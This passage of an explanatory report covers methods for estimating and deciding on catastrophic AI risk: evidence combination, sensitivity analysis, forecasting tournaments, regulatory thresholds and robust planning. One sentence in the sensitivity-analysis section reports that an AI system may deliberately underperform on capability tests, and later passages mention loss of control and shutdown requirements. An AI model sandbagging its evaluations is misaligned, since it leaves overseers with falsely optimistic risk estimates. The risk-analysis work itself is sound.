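Dempster also proposed a rule for combining evidence from independent sources. The analyst multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the outcomes the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs whose overlap is C] / (1 − K),

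where K is the total conflict.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous counterexample to Dempster's rule for combining evidence. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. The rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and scales the remainder up to 100%, which makes the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

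The same can happen with AI experts. Suppose one gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to a catastrophe caused by misuse, while another gives 99% to a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled behaviour and 1% to one caused by misuse. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule would give 100% to a catastrophe caused by misuse.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the problem is the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and if both zeros are correct, only the tumour remains. Logarithmic pooling would give the same answer. But experts who say zero often mean "very unlikely", and allowing for that changes the result completely. If the analyst leaves 10% of each AI expert's mass uncommitted, the rule gives masses of 47% to no catastrophe, 47% to uncontrolled behaviour and only 1% to misuse, with 5% uncommitted. Even then, it discards 81% of the original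 products as conflict.

An analyst should therefore not use Dempster's rule to merge experts who strongly disagree, because scaling away the conflict hides the disagreement readers most need to know about. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys alternatives, including Yager's rule, which leaves the conflicting mass uncommitted. For Zadeh's patient, Yager's rule would give the tumour a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 100%. Such wide bounds barely help with the diagnosis, but they make the conflict obvious. Averaging the experts' masses, as in linear pooling, would keep the tumour at 1%.

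The rule can also mislead when the experts agree. If two experts each assign 60% to catastrophe and leave 40% uncommitted, the combined belief is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. As with multiplicative pooling, that is too high if both relied on the same report.

### Possibility theory

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) lists possibility theory among the suggested ways to represent uncertainty in AI evaluation. The theory gives each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, with at least one outcome at 1. The possibility of an event is the highest degree among the outcomes it includes, not their sum, and its necessity is one minus the possibility that it doesn't occur. This corresponds to a belief function whose sets are nested, so it suits an expert who gives a narrow range with low confidence and wider ranges with higher confidence. It can't represent the residual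 example, which has a belief of 2.1% and a plausibility of 12.1%, because an event can have a necessity above zero only if its possibility is 1.

### Use in published AI risk estimates

A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no published AI risk estimate that uses these tools. The search may have missed some papers, but Touzet and colleagues also observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Murray and colleagues considered Dempster–Shafer theory and networks of probability ranges for SaferAI's models. They acknowledge that these methods represent ranges of belief clearly, but chose a Bayesian network with ordinary distributions, partly because the alternatives can be computationally demanding.

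The work involved is a reasonable objection to calculating bounds for a large network, but Fréchet bounds require only addition and comparison. In the earlier example of two routes into a company's network, with success probabilities of 30% and 20%, assuming independence gave a 44% chance that at least one works. Without that assumption, the bounds are 30% and 50%, and an analyst could report them beside the 44% without asking the experts anything more.

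## Checking an estimate that events have not yet tested

After combining the experts' answers into a figure or a range, an analyst still doesn't know whether the result is any good. Jackson and colleagues point out that the events that would validate it are the ones risk models exist to prevent. Besides checking that each expert's answers are consistent, the analyst can find out which assumptions the conclusion depends on, whether other people reach a similar answer, and whether the more ordinary parts of the risk model fit the records.

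### Varying the inputs and the structure

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and recalculating the result. It is most useful when the analyst has a particular decision in mind. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 3% chance of the invented catastrophe, so the analyst's estimate of 2.35% is acceptable. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the estimate, and the value of each input that would raise it to 3%.

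| Input (invented) | Analyst's value | Reasonable range | Total risk | Value that gives a total of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on weak safeguards | 20% | 5% to 40% | 0.87% to 4.33% | 27% |
| Risk under weak safeguards | 10% | 2% to 30% | 0.75% to 6.35% | 13% |
| Risk under strong safeguards | 1% | 0.2% to 3% | 2.11% to 2.95% | 3.2% |
| Risk under slow progress | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2.31% to 2.55% | 1.4% |

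Only the two inputs about weak safeguards can change the conclusion when varied within their ranges, but a small change in either is enough. Few people could justify choosing a conditional risk of 10% over 13%, so the analyst shouldn't assure the regulator that the risk is below the limit.

Changing one input at a time can also miss the effect of combined changes. Raising the weight on weak safeguards to 25%, or the conditional risk under weak safeguards to 12%, gives a total of about 2.8%. Making both changes gives 3.3%, which is over the limit.

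The analyst should vary the structure in the same way. Different assumptions about how much the two threat pathways overlap gave totals between 1.38% and 2.55%, so they can't raise the total above 3%. A residual scenario with a weight of 5% would raise it above 3% if its conditional risk were above about 15%. The analyst should therefore spend more time on the residual than on the overlap.

Jackson and colleagues note that an error in an input matters less if large changes in that input barely affect the result. This holds only for the risk model as it stands, because sensitivity analysis can't detect an input that the analyst left out. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that SaferAI's risk models assume capability tests are accurate, but testers may not try hard enough to bring out an AI system's abilities, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either problem would make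 all the risk models too optimistic. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if included, would influence the results more than any other input.

### Dividing a difference among the inputs

Suppose an analyst gives the weak-safeguards scenario a weight of 20% and a conditional risk of 10%, while a colleague gives it a weight of 40% and a conditional risk of 30%. Counting only that scenario, the analyst's risk is 20% × 10% = 2% and the colleague's is 40% × 30% = 12%. How much of the ten-point gap comes from each input depends on which one the analyst changes first.

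| Order of changes (invented) | Effect of the weight | Effect of the conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, then conditional risk | 2 points (2% to 4%) | 8 points (4% to 12%) |
| Conditional risk, then weight | 6 points (6% to 12%) | 4 points (2% to 6%) |
| Average | 4 points | 6 points |

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

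φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [f(S and i) − f(S)].

The sum covers all n! orders in which the analyst could change the inputs. S is the set of inputs changed before i in a given order, and f is the result when the inputs in brackets have their new values and the rest have their old ones. Shapley values add up to the whole difference.

Murray et al. applied this method to the logarithm of the risk in SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, because the factors in their risk models multiply. With logarithms, the order no longer matters, and each factor's value is the logarithm of its own multiplier. In the example above, the colleague's weight is twice the analyst's and the conditional risk is three times as high, so the weight accounts for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the difference in log risk.

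They then scaled the values so that their sizes, ignoring minus signs, add up to 100%. If AI quadrupled the number of attackers but halved the damage per attack, the shares would be 67% and −33%. These percentages don't show how much the risk changed overall, so a factor with a large share may have had only a small effect.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people make the estimates. If the order changes, the analyst has no firm basis for saying which input matters most. In SaferAI's results, the order varied widely between scenarios. Getting into the victim's network was among the most influential steps in many of them but had a negative share in others. Murray and colleagues suspect that some negative shares arise because the simulated experts tend to give narrower ranges than the baseline, in which case those shares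 are due more to the estimators than to AI.

Shapley values show why two results differ. To find which input is responsible for most of the uncertainty, Murray and colleagues instead used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total risk would change, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of one factor. All four factors contributed to a similar degree, so research on any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

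### Risk models built separately

A second team can build a risk model of the same harm, over the same period and under the same conditions, without seeing the first team's work. Murray and colleagues suggest that in future several experts could each build a risk model and then try to reach a consensus, because reviewers of a finished model may stay too close to its numbers. This would take more resources.

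If the two teams' structures need the same inputs, the teams can swap inputs to find out why their answers differ. Suppose team A gets 2.35% and team B gets 8%. Team A's inputs give 3% in team B's structure, and team B's inputs give 6.5% in team A's. Averaging over the two orders, as before, attributes about 1.1 points of the gap to the structures and 4.6 points to the inputs, so the teams should discuss their inputs first. The teams can't make this swap if their structures need different inputs, and Jackson and colleagues consider comparing the outputs of such structures a challenge in itself.

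SaferAI's comparison of human and simulated experts was a weaker test because both groups supplied inputs to the same risk model. Any flaw in the model's structure would affect both results. In earlier trials, the simulated experts' answers closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This offers limited reassurance, since simulated experts can hardly match both human groups if the groups disagree.

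### Backtesting against poor records

Backtesting means running a risk model on a past period and comparing its output with what happened. It can test the parts of the model that concern common events, but not the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

In the invented cyberattack example, 100 groups each made ten attempts a year and succeeded 2% of the time, which implies 20 successful attacks a year. Suppose last year's records show only eight. The risk model may be too pessimistic, or victims may have reported only 40% of the successful attacks. If the analyst knows only that victims report between 20% and 80% of them, the true number was between 10 and 40. The backtest would then be evidence against a risk model that predicted 100 successful attacks, but not against one that predicted 15 or 35.

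Errors can also cancel out. Two hundred groups with a 1% success rate would produce the same 20 successes, so the analyst should test each factor separately where possible, but the records are often inadequate. According to Murray and colleagues, attackers tend to reveal only their successes, and companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations and can't report those they never noticed. Sources also give widely different figures for the same statistic. Jackson and colleagues add that incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. Analysts also need attacks made without AI as a baseline, and these will become harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

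Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline risk. Suppose a certain kind of attack hasn't happened in 50 years. If its yearly probability had been constant and above 5.8%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of going that long without one. But 50 years without an attack would be unsurprising at either 1% or 0.01% a year, so the record can't help the analyst choose between those figures. It is also little evidence of the risk from attackers with much better AI systems.

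Analysts can also publish predictions before the evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues hope to do this for uplift studies. They also point to one of their ransomware models, which predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the researchers will have a reason to revise the risk model. If it does, the cause may still be unclear, because AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

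### Planting errors for a reviewer

When records are missing, the analyst depends on reviewers to catch mistakes, and can test the reviewers by adding deliberate errors, as in the SaferAI test mentioned earlier. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model. The table shows those three and how the cybersecurity expert responded.

| Step in the attack | Original probability | Falsified probability | Expert's response |
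|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

Murray and colleagues conclude from his three objections that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. The test shows that the false but plausible reasons given for each number didn't persuade this reviewer. But he knew in advance that the scenario might contain falsified values, which most reviewers have no reason to suspect. Two of his three objections were also mild. In a normal review, an analyst might have responded to "a little high" by lowering 90% to 85%, leaving most of the error in place.

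Three errors are too few to measure even this reviewer's reliability. Someone who catches only half of such errors would catch all three 12.5% of the time. The published log also includes only his comments on the falsified steps, so readers cannot tell whether he called genuine figures wrong too. If he had done so for six of the nine genuine figures, catching all three errors would be much weaker evidence of skill, since a person who picked nine of the twelve steps at random would include all three falsified ones 38% of the time.

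The original figures may have been wrong too. Murray and colleagues' notes describe the evidence for all three as weak, so the test shows only that the expert was closer to the team's view than to the falsified one. It also didn't check whether the expert would notice a missing step or a false assumption of independence, which are harder to spot than a strange number. A stronger test would use several reviewers and errors of different sizes, including some in the structure, and would count false alarms.

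### The 2022 tournament

Another way to check an estimate is to examine the track record of the people who made it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to learn whether people who forecast short-run questions accurately tend to hold particular views about long-run risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 169 superforecasters and experts took part. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well in writing.

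| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the discussions changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The tournament's experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

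A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who responded gave 1%, up from the 0.225% they had given in the tournament for extinction from AI. The experts gave 6%, up from 2%. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause. But the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament and still six times when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what would happen after AGI arrives.

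### What short-run accuracy can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters.

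Giving the two groups equal weight puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1.7%. Giving the experts 80% of the weight raises this to 2.5%, and giving the superforecasters 80% lowers it to 0.9%. The groups were equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to favor either. The superforecasters made larger errors on AI, which is some reason to trust them less about when powerful AI will arrive, but timing is only part of their estimate. Their conditional answer suggests that even if fast progress convinced them that AGI was certain by 2070, they would raise their estimate only to about 1%, still far below the experts' corresponding 6%.

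None of the 38 questions tested what happens after AGI arrives. The AI questions also aren't independent of one another, because one surprise, such as a better training method, can make a forecaster wrong about several benchmarks at once.

Short-run results can favour one camp only on questions where the camps gave different forecasts. In the tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. Even when forecasts differ, one result may shift the weights only slightly. If one camp gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 50%, someone who weighted the camps equally should raise the first camp's weight only from 50% to 54.5% when the event happens. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about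 as well as those who expected it later. The small difference in favour of those who expected it later was not statistically significant.

### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the best forecasters, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast. The closer these predictions are to what those groups actually forecast, the higher the score. The hope is that anyone trying to predict the views of careful, well-informed people will have to think through the same evidence. Hadshar cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-run questions.

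People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. An analyst who trusted the scores would therefore cut the experts' estimate by more than 90%.

That would be a large change to base on the five experts in the top fifth. There is also no evidence yet that the scores predict accuracy over decades. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their colleagues' opinions.

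High scores may also reflect a common habit of assuming that other people think as we do. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% and guessed that most superforecasters agreed would have scored well without any special insight, while someone who put it at 10% and made the same assumption would have scored badly. Their scores would depend on how close their own estimates were to the group's, even if the whole group was wrong about AI.

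## Reporting the estimate and deciding with it

Someone who sees only "2.35%" can't tell whether it is a best guess or an upper limit, or which possible worlds it covers. An analyst who wants others to act on an estimate has to supply that information too.

### A reporting form

The analyst in the invented example could report the estimate like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm | An event in which the misuse or uncontrolled behaviour of AI systems kills at least one million people |
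| Period | Until the end of 2035 |
| Conditions | Progress is fast if an AI system can do a month of a software engineer's work without help by the end of 2030. Safeguards are strong if every country where companies build such systems requires an outside safety test before release |
| Conditional risks | Slow progress 0.1%; fast with strong safeguards 1%; fast with weak safeguards 10% |
| Scenario weights | 50%, 30% and 20%, in the same order |
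| Total risk | 2.35% |
| Range | 0.87% to 4.33% |
| What the range covers | Any weight from 5% to 40% on fast progress with weak safeguards |
| What the range leaves out | Doubt about the conditional risks, a residual scenario, and flaws in the risk models |

Doubt about the conditional risk under weak safeguards would widen the range from 0.87%–4.33% to 0.47%–12.3%. Without the last two rows, readers would probably assume that the true risk almost certainly lies within the narrower range. The analyst should also give the date of the estimate and say who supplied the judgements.

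In 1996 the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels of detail in treating uncertainty. At level 0, an analyst only identifies a hazard. Level 1 is a worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound and level 3 a best estimate. At level 4, the analyst gives the probability of every amount of harm, as in Kaplan and Garrick's curve. At level 5, the analyst draws several curves to show doubt about the probabilities themselves. The form above contains a best estimate and some of the doubt shown at level 5, but only for one point on the curve, a million deaths. More detail isn't always worth the work. An analyst can reject a safeguard without drawing the curves if it wouldn't be worth its cost even at the plausible upper bound.

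The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, while confidence reflects how good the evidence is and how well its sources agree. The analyst could write "2.35%, low confidence" to show that the figure is a best guess based on limited evidence.

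The IPCC also links its likelihood terms to numbers, such as "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%. This scale is too coarse for catastrophes, because 0.87% and 4.33% both count as very unlikely, but a government might reasonably ignore the first and spend heavily to reduce the second.

### Ratings in words

AI companies often use such words without a numerical scale. In the system cards it published about new AI systems in 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what people intend, as "very low" and later as "low". Readers can tell that the rating got worse, but not whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

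European rules allow ratings of this kind. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for such AI from 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter commits companies to estimating the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable AI (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these estimates should draw on risk modelling, tests and monitoring after release.

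A company may report its risk estimate as a single score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or numerical ranges for probability and damage. The single score is the least informative, because "moderate" could describe a likely small harm or an unlikely disaster.

Companies must also say how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes this as a duty to set clear and measurable thresholds. Under the Code, companies must define risk tiers by what an AI system can do, and may add risk estimates. A company can therefore declare a risk acceptable because its system hasn't reached a certain capability, without comparing a probability of harm with a limit.

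### Deciding with a range

Suppose the invented catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a government can buy a safeguard that costs 1 unit and halves the risk in every scenario. If the risk is p, the expected loss is 100p without the safeguard and 1 + 50p with it. These are equal when p is 2%, so the safeguard is worth buying only if p is above 2%. The range from 0.87% to 4.33% includes values on both sides of 2%, so the decision depends on how the government treats the range.

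| Decision rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss at 2.35% | 2.35 | 2.18 | Buy |
| Lowest expected loss in the worst case | 4.33 | 3.17 | Buy |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1.17 | 0.57 | Buy |
| Allow any option that is best somewhere in the range | Best below 2% | Best above 2% | Either |
| Weighted average of the worst and best cases | Depends on the weight | Depends on the weight | Buy if the worst case gets more than about 0.33 |

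The simplest rule is to minimise expected loss at the central estimate, but this treats a well-supported 2.35% the same as a rough guess of 2.35%. The decision is also close enough that lowering the weight on weak safeguards from 20% to 16% would reverse it, by bringing the total just below 2%.

The worst-case rule compares the options at whichever probability in the range is least favourable to each. Here "worst case" means the highest probability in the range, not the catastrophe itself. A government that compared the worst outcomes instead would never buy the safeguard, because a catastrophe costs 100 units without it and 101 with it. The main objection to the rule is that the decision depends entirely on one end of the range, which often has the least evidence behind it. If the upper end were 12.3%, the government would pay up to 6.15 units for the same safeguard, even if most of the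 evidence pointed to a risk near 1%.

Regret is the difference between the expected loss of the chosen option and that of the best option at the same probability. Buying the safeguard causes the most regret at 0.87%, where it costs 1 unit and reduces the expected loss by 0.43. Not buying it causes the most regret at 4.33%, where the government saves 1 unit but misses a 2.17 reduction in expected loss. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is buying the safeguard.

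This rule can give odd results when the government gains another option. Suppose a voluntary testing pledge would have an expected loss of 0.2 at the low end of the range and 6 at the high end, because companies keep the pledge only when the danger is small. Compared with the pledge, the safeguard's regret at the low end rises to 1.23, while the largest regret from doing nothing stays at 1.17. The rule now recommends doing nothing, even though the government wouldn't choose the pledge, which has the largest regret of any option.

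Isaac Levi proposed a rule called E-admissibility, which keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Here the rule keeps both options, which accurately reflects the evidence but doesn't tell the government which to choose. A government free to choose either option every time could also turn down two safeguards that together would be certain to save more than they cost, as in Elga's pair of bets.

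The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between the worst and best cases. If the worst case has a weight of α, the rule gives the same choice here as an expected-loss calculation with a risk of

α × 4.33% + (1 − α) × 0.87%.

This exceeds 2% when α is above about 0.33. The objection is that α expresses how cautious the government is, and no evidence about AI can show whether α should be 0.3 or 0.4.

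The smooth ambiguity model, by the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, uses a second-order distribution instead of a bare range. For each possible probability p, the government calculates the expected loss L(p), applies a function φ that makes large expected losses count more than proportionally, and averages the results:

V = μ(p₁) × φ(L(p₁)) + … + μ(pₙ) × φ(L(pₙ)).

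Here μ(p) is the weight on each probability, and the best option has the lowest V. Suppose the government puts 70% of the weight on a risk of 0.87% and 30% on 4.33%. The average risk is 1.9%, so a government minimising expected loss would not buy the safeguard. If φ squares each expected loss, however, V is 6.1 without the safeguard and 4.4 with it, so the government buys it. The drawback is that the government needs both the weights, which it may not be able to justify, and a function for its dislike of ambiguity.

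Most of these rules favour the safeguard partly because its break-even point is close to the low end of the range. If the safeguard cost 1.5 units, the break-even point would be 3%. The worst-case rule would still favour buying it, but minimax regret and minimising expected loss at 2.35% would not. A decision-maker should therefore choose the rule before seeing which option it favours.

All the rules also assume that the catastrophe's cost is known. If it were 300 units instead of 100, the original safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above 0.67%. The whole range lies above that threshold, so every rule in the table would favour buying it.

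### What has to stay below the line

Regulators often prefer a limit to a comparison of costs, because a limit also protects people who don't benefit from the activity that endangers them. In one framework that Touzet and colleagues describe, developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and the regulator compares the result with a limit set in advance. If the result is a range, the regulator has to say which part of it must stay below the limit.

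*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) examined the limits that AI companies set for themselves. Most of these limits depend on a yes-or-no judgement about an AI system's abilities, expressed in words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Many companies also compare a new system with earlier AI systems instead of with a world without them, so the risk can grow a little with each release without exceeding the limit.

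A few companies set numerical limits. Magic, an AI developer, includes among its limits a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a limit based on whether AI more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later removed it for reasons Jackson and Raman's team don't know.

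They propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. In their phishing example, the variables include how well the AI system writes, how skilled the attacker is and how often email filters catch the message. The network combines these into the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. The final variable in a larger network could be the level of risk, with the values "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network.

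This approach makes the estimate easier to inspect, but if the network assigned "intolerable" a probability of 6%, a regulator would still need to know whether that was too high. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as intolerable is a question for society rather than statistics. Someone must also specify which results should lead to monitoring, restrictions or other measures.

Suppose the regulator's limit for the invented catastrophe is 3%. The table shows several figures the regulator could compare with that limit. The middle two rows assume that the weight on weak safeguards is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

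| Figure that must stay below 3% (invented) | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 2.35% | Pass |
| Mean | 2.60% | Pass |
| 95th percentile | 4.16% | Fail |
| Upper bound | 4.33% | Fail |

A limit on the mean risk is consistent with minimising expected loss, but developers then gain nothing by reducing uncertainty. One AI system with a risk between 2% and 3% and another with a risk between 0% and 5% could both have a mean of 2.5% and pass.

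Requiring the upper bound to stay below the limit rewards developers who find evidence to rule out high values, but it also rewards those who leave awkward possibilities out of their analysis. For the same system, a careful analyst who includes doubt about the conditional risks reports an upper bound of 12.3%, while one who omits it reports 4.33%. A regulator using this rule therefore has to specify which kinds of doubt the range must cover.

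A percentile is a compromise, but it requires weighting the values in the range, and the choice of weights can change the result. With the even weights above, the 70th percentile is 3.3%, which fails, but with a triangular distribution over the same range that peaks at 2.35%, it is 2.9%, which passes.

The EU Code instead requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the AI system after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. With a margin of one percentage point, the central estimate would have to stay below 2% to meet the 3% limit, so an estimate of 2.35% would fail. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, so companies have to choose and justify one.

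Regulators can set some requirements that don't depend on probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilistic assessments with deterministic requirements, which apply however unlikely the failure seems. A deterministic requirement for AI might be that operators must always be able to shut a system down. Proving that a system meets such a requirement is difficult, because developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, and can't fully explain how they work.

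### Planning without weights

Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, then change it and test it again. For the invented safeguard, they would find that it does not pay for itself if the weight on weak safeguards is below about 16%. The government then has to judge only whether the weight is above or below that threshold, which is a narrower question than how large the risk is. It can also look for a policy that works on both sides of the threshold.

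One candidate is to prepare now and buy the safeguard only if fast progress with weak safeguards actually occurs. Suppose the preparation costs 0.1 units, and the safeguard still halves the risk when the government buys it later. The expected losses are then:

| Weight on weak safeguards (invented) | Do nothing | Buy now | Prepare and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 2.35 | 2.18 | 1.65 |
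| 40% | 4.33 | 3.17 | 2.83 |

Preparing and waiting is best throughout the range, so the government doesn't need to agree on a weight. This result depends on the government acting in time. If a late safeguard cut the risk by only a quarter, then at a weight of 40% waiting would have an expected loss of 3.83 and buying now would be better.

Governments already plan this way for some other emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) recommends that governments identify the abilities they would need in many different AI crises instead of ranking the crises by likelihood. Its example of what can go wrong is the UK, where pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government prepared for influenza but didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, so its response was ineffective.

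Mengesha and colleagues grouped AI crises into four classes: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. They divided each class into eight kinds of scenario using three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then rated government capabilities, such as stopping the deployment of an AI system. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability was applicable, ready to use and necessary, how well it would work, and how much harm using it would cause.

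They used these ratings to calculate the share of scenarios in which each capability met various conditions. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most conditions. The main exception was the condition that a capability could stop a crisis outright, which mobilising institutions met in 4% of scenarios and containing deployment met in 32%. If rankings usually agree, a government can start with the top-ranked capabilities without first deciding how cautious to be.

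The evidence for this agreement is thin. The team assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, gave each at most two ratings, and supplied the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. The team doesn't hold strongly to the results.

The method also doesn't avoid weights entirely. Counting the share of scenarios gives each scenario the same influence, so a type of scenario gets more weight when more scenarios of that type are included. As an example of how this can distort a plan, Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 scenarios the US government used for national planning involved terrorism, which favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorists. The team's eight combinations in each class make the selection more transparent. But when several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe one, which again favours some capabilities over others.

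*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by researchers at RAND, distinguishes investments that are useful in any scenario, such as training government staff to evaluate AI systems, from policies whose value depends on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if dangerous systems will come soon, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if they won't.

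People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. The RAND researchers see some merit in this argument, but note that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Preparation also has less visible drawbacks, such as regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. The researchers still recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines for security against dangerous capabilities.

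A government that waits for a signal also has to decide what to do when it comes. The RAND researchers recommend clear triggers for reviewing a policy, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but advise against automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. A government that relies on "prepare and wait" therefore needs some protection against failing to act on the signal, such as a budget and legal powers that already exist when it arrives.

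### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic and reject each one for AI.

Forecasters can extrapolate from similar events, as car insurers do from past accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can also calculate a risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids this way, using thousands of observed small impacts and the physics of collisions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A quarter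 of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability of at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Showing which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

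A test using only rare events would be much faster. If a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happened, the forecaster would probably be exaggerating, since this would happen only 5% of the time if the 1% estimates were right. But those events would have to come from subjects other than AI catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take part in forecasting. They accept that there may be reasons for estimates to be too low, but find those less persuasive. They think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. Even a small exaggeration could change policy drastically, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

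Numbers don't necessarily make discussion clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

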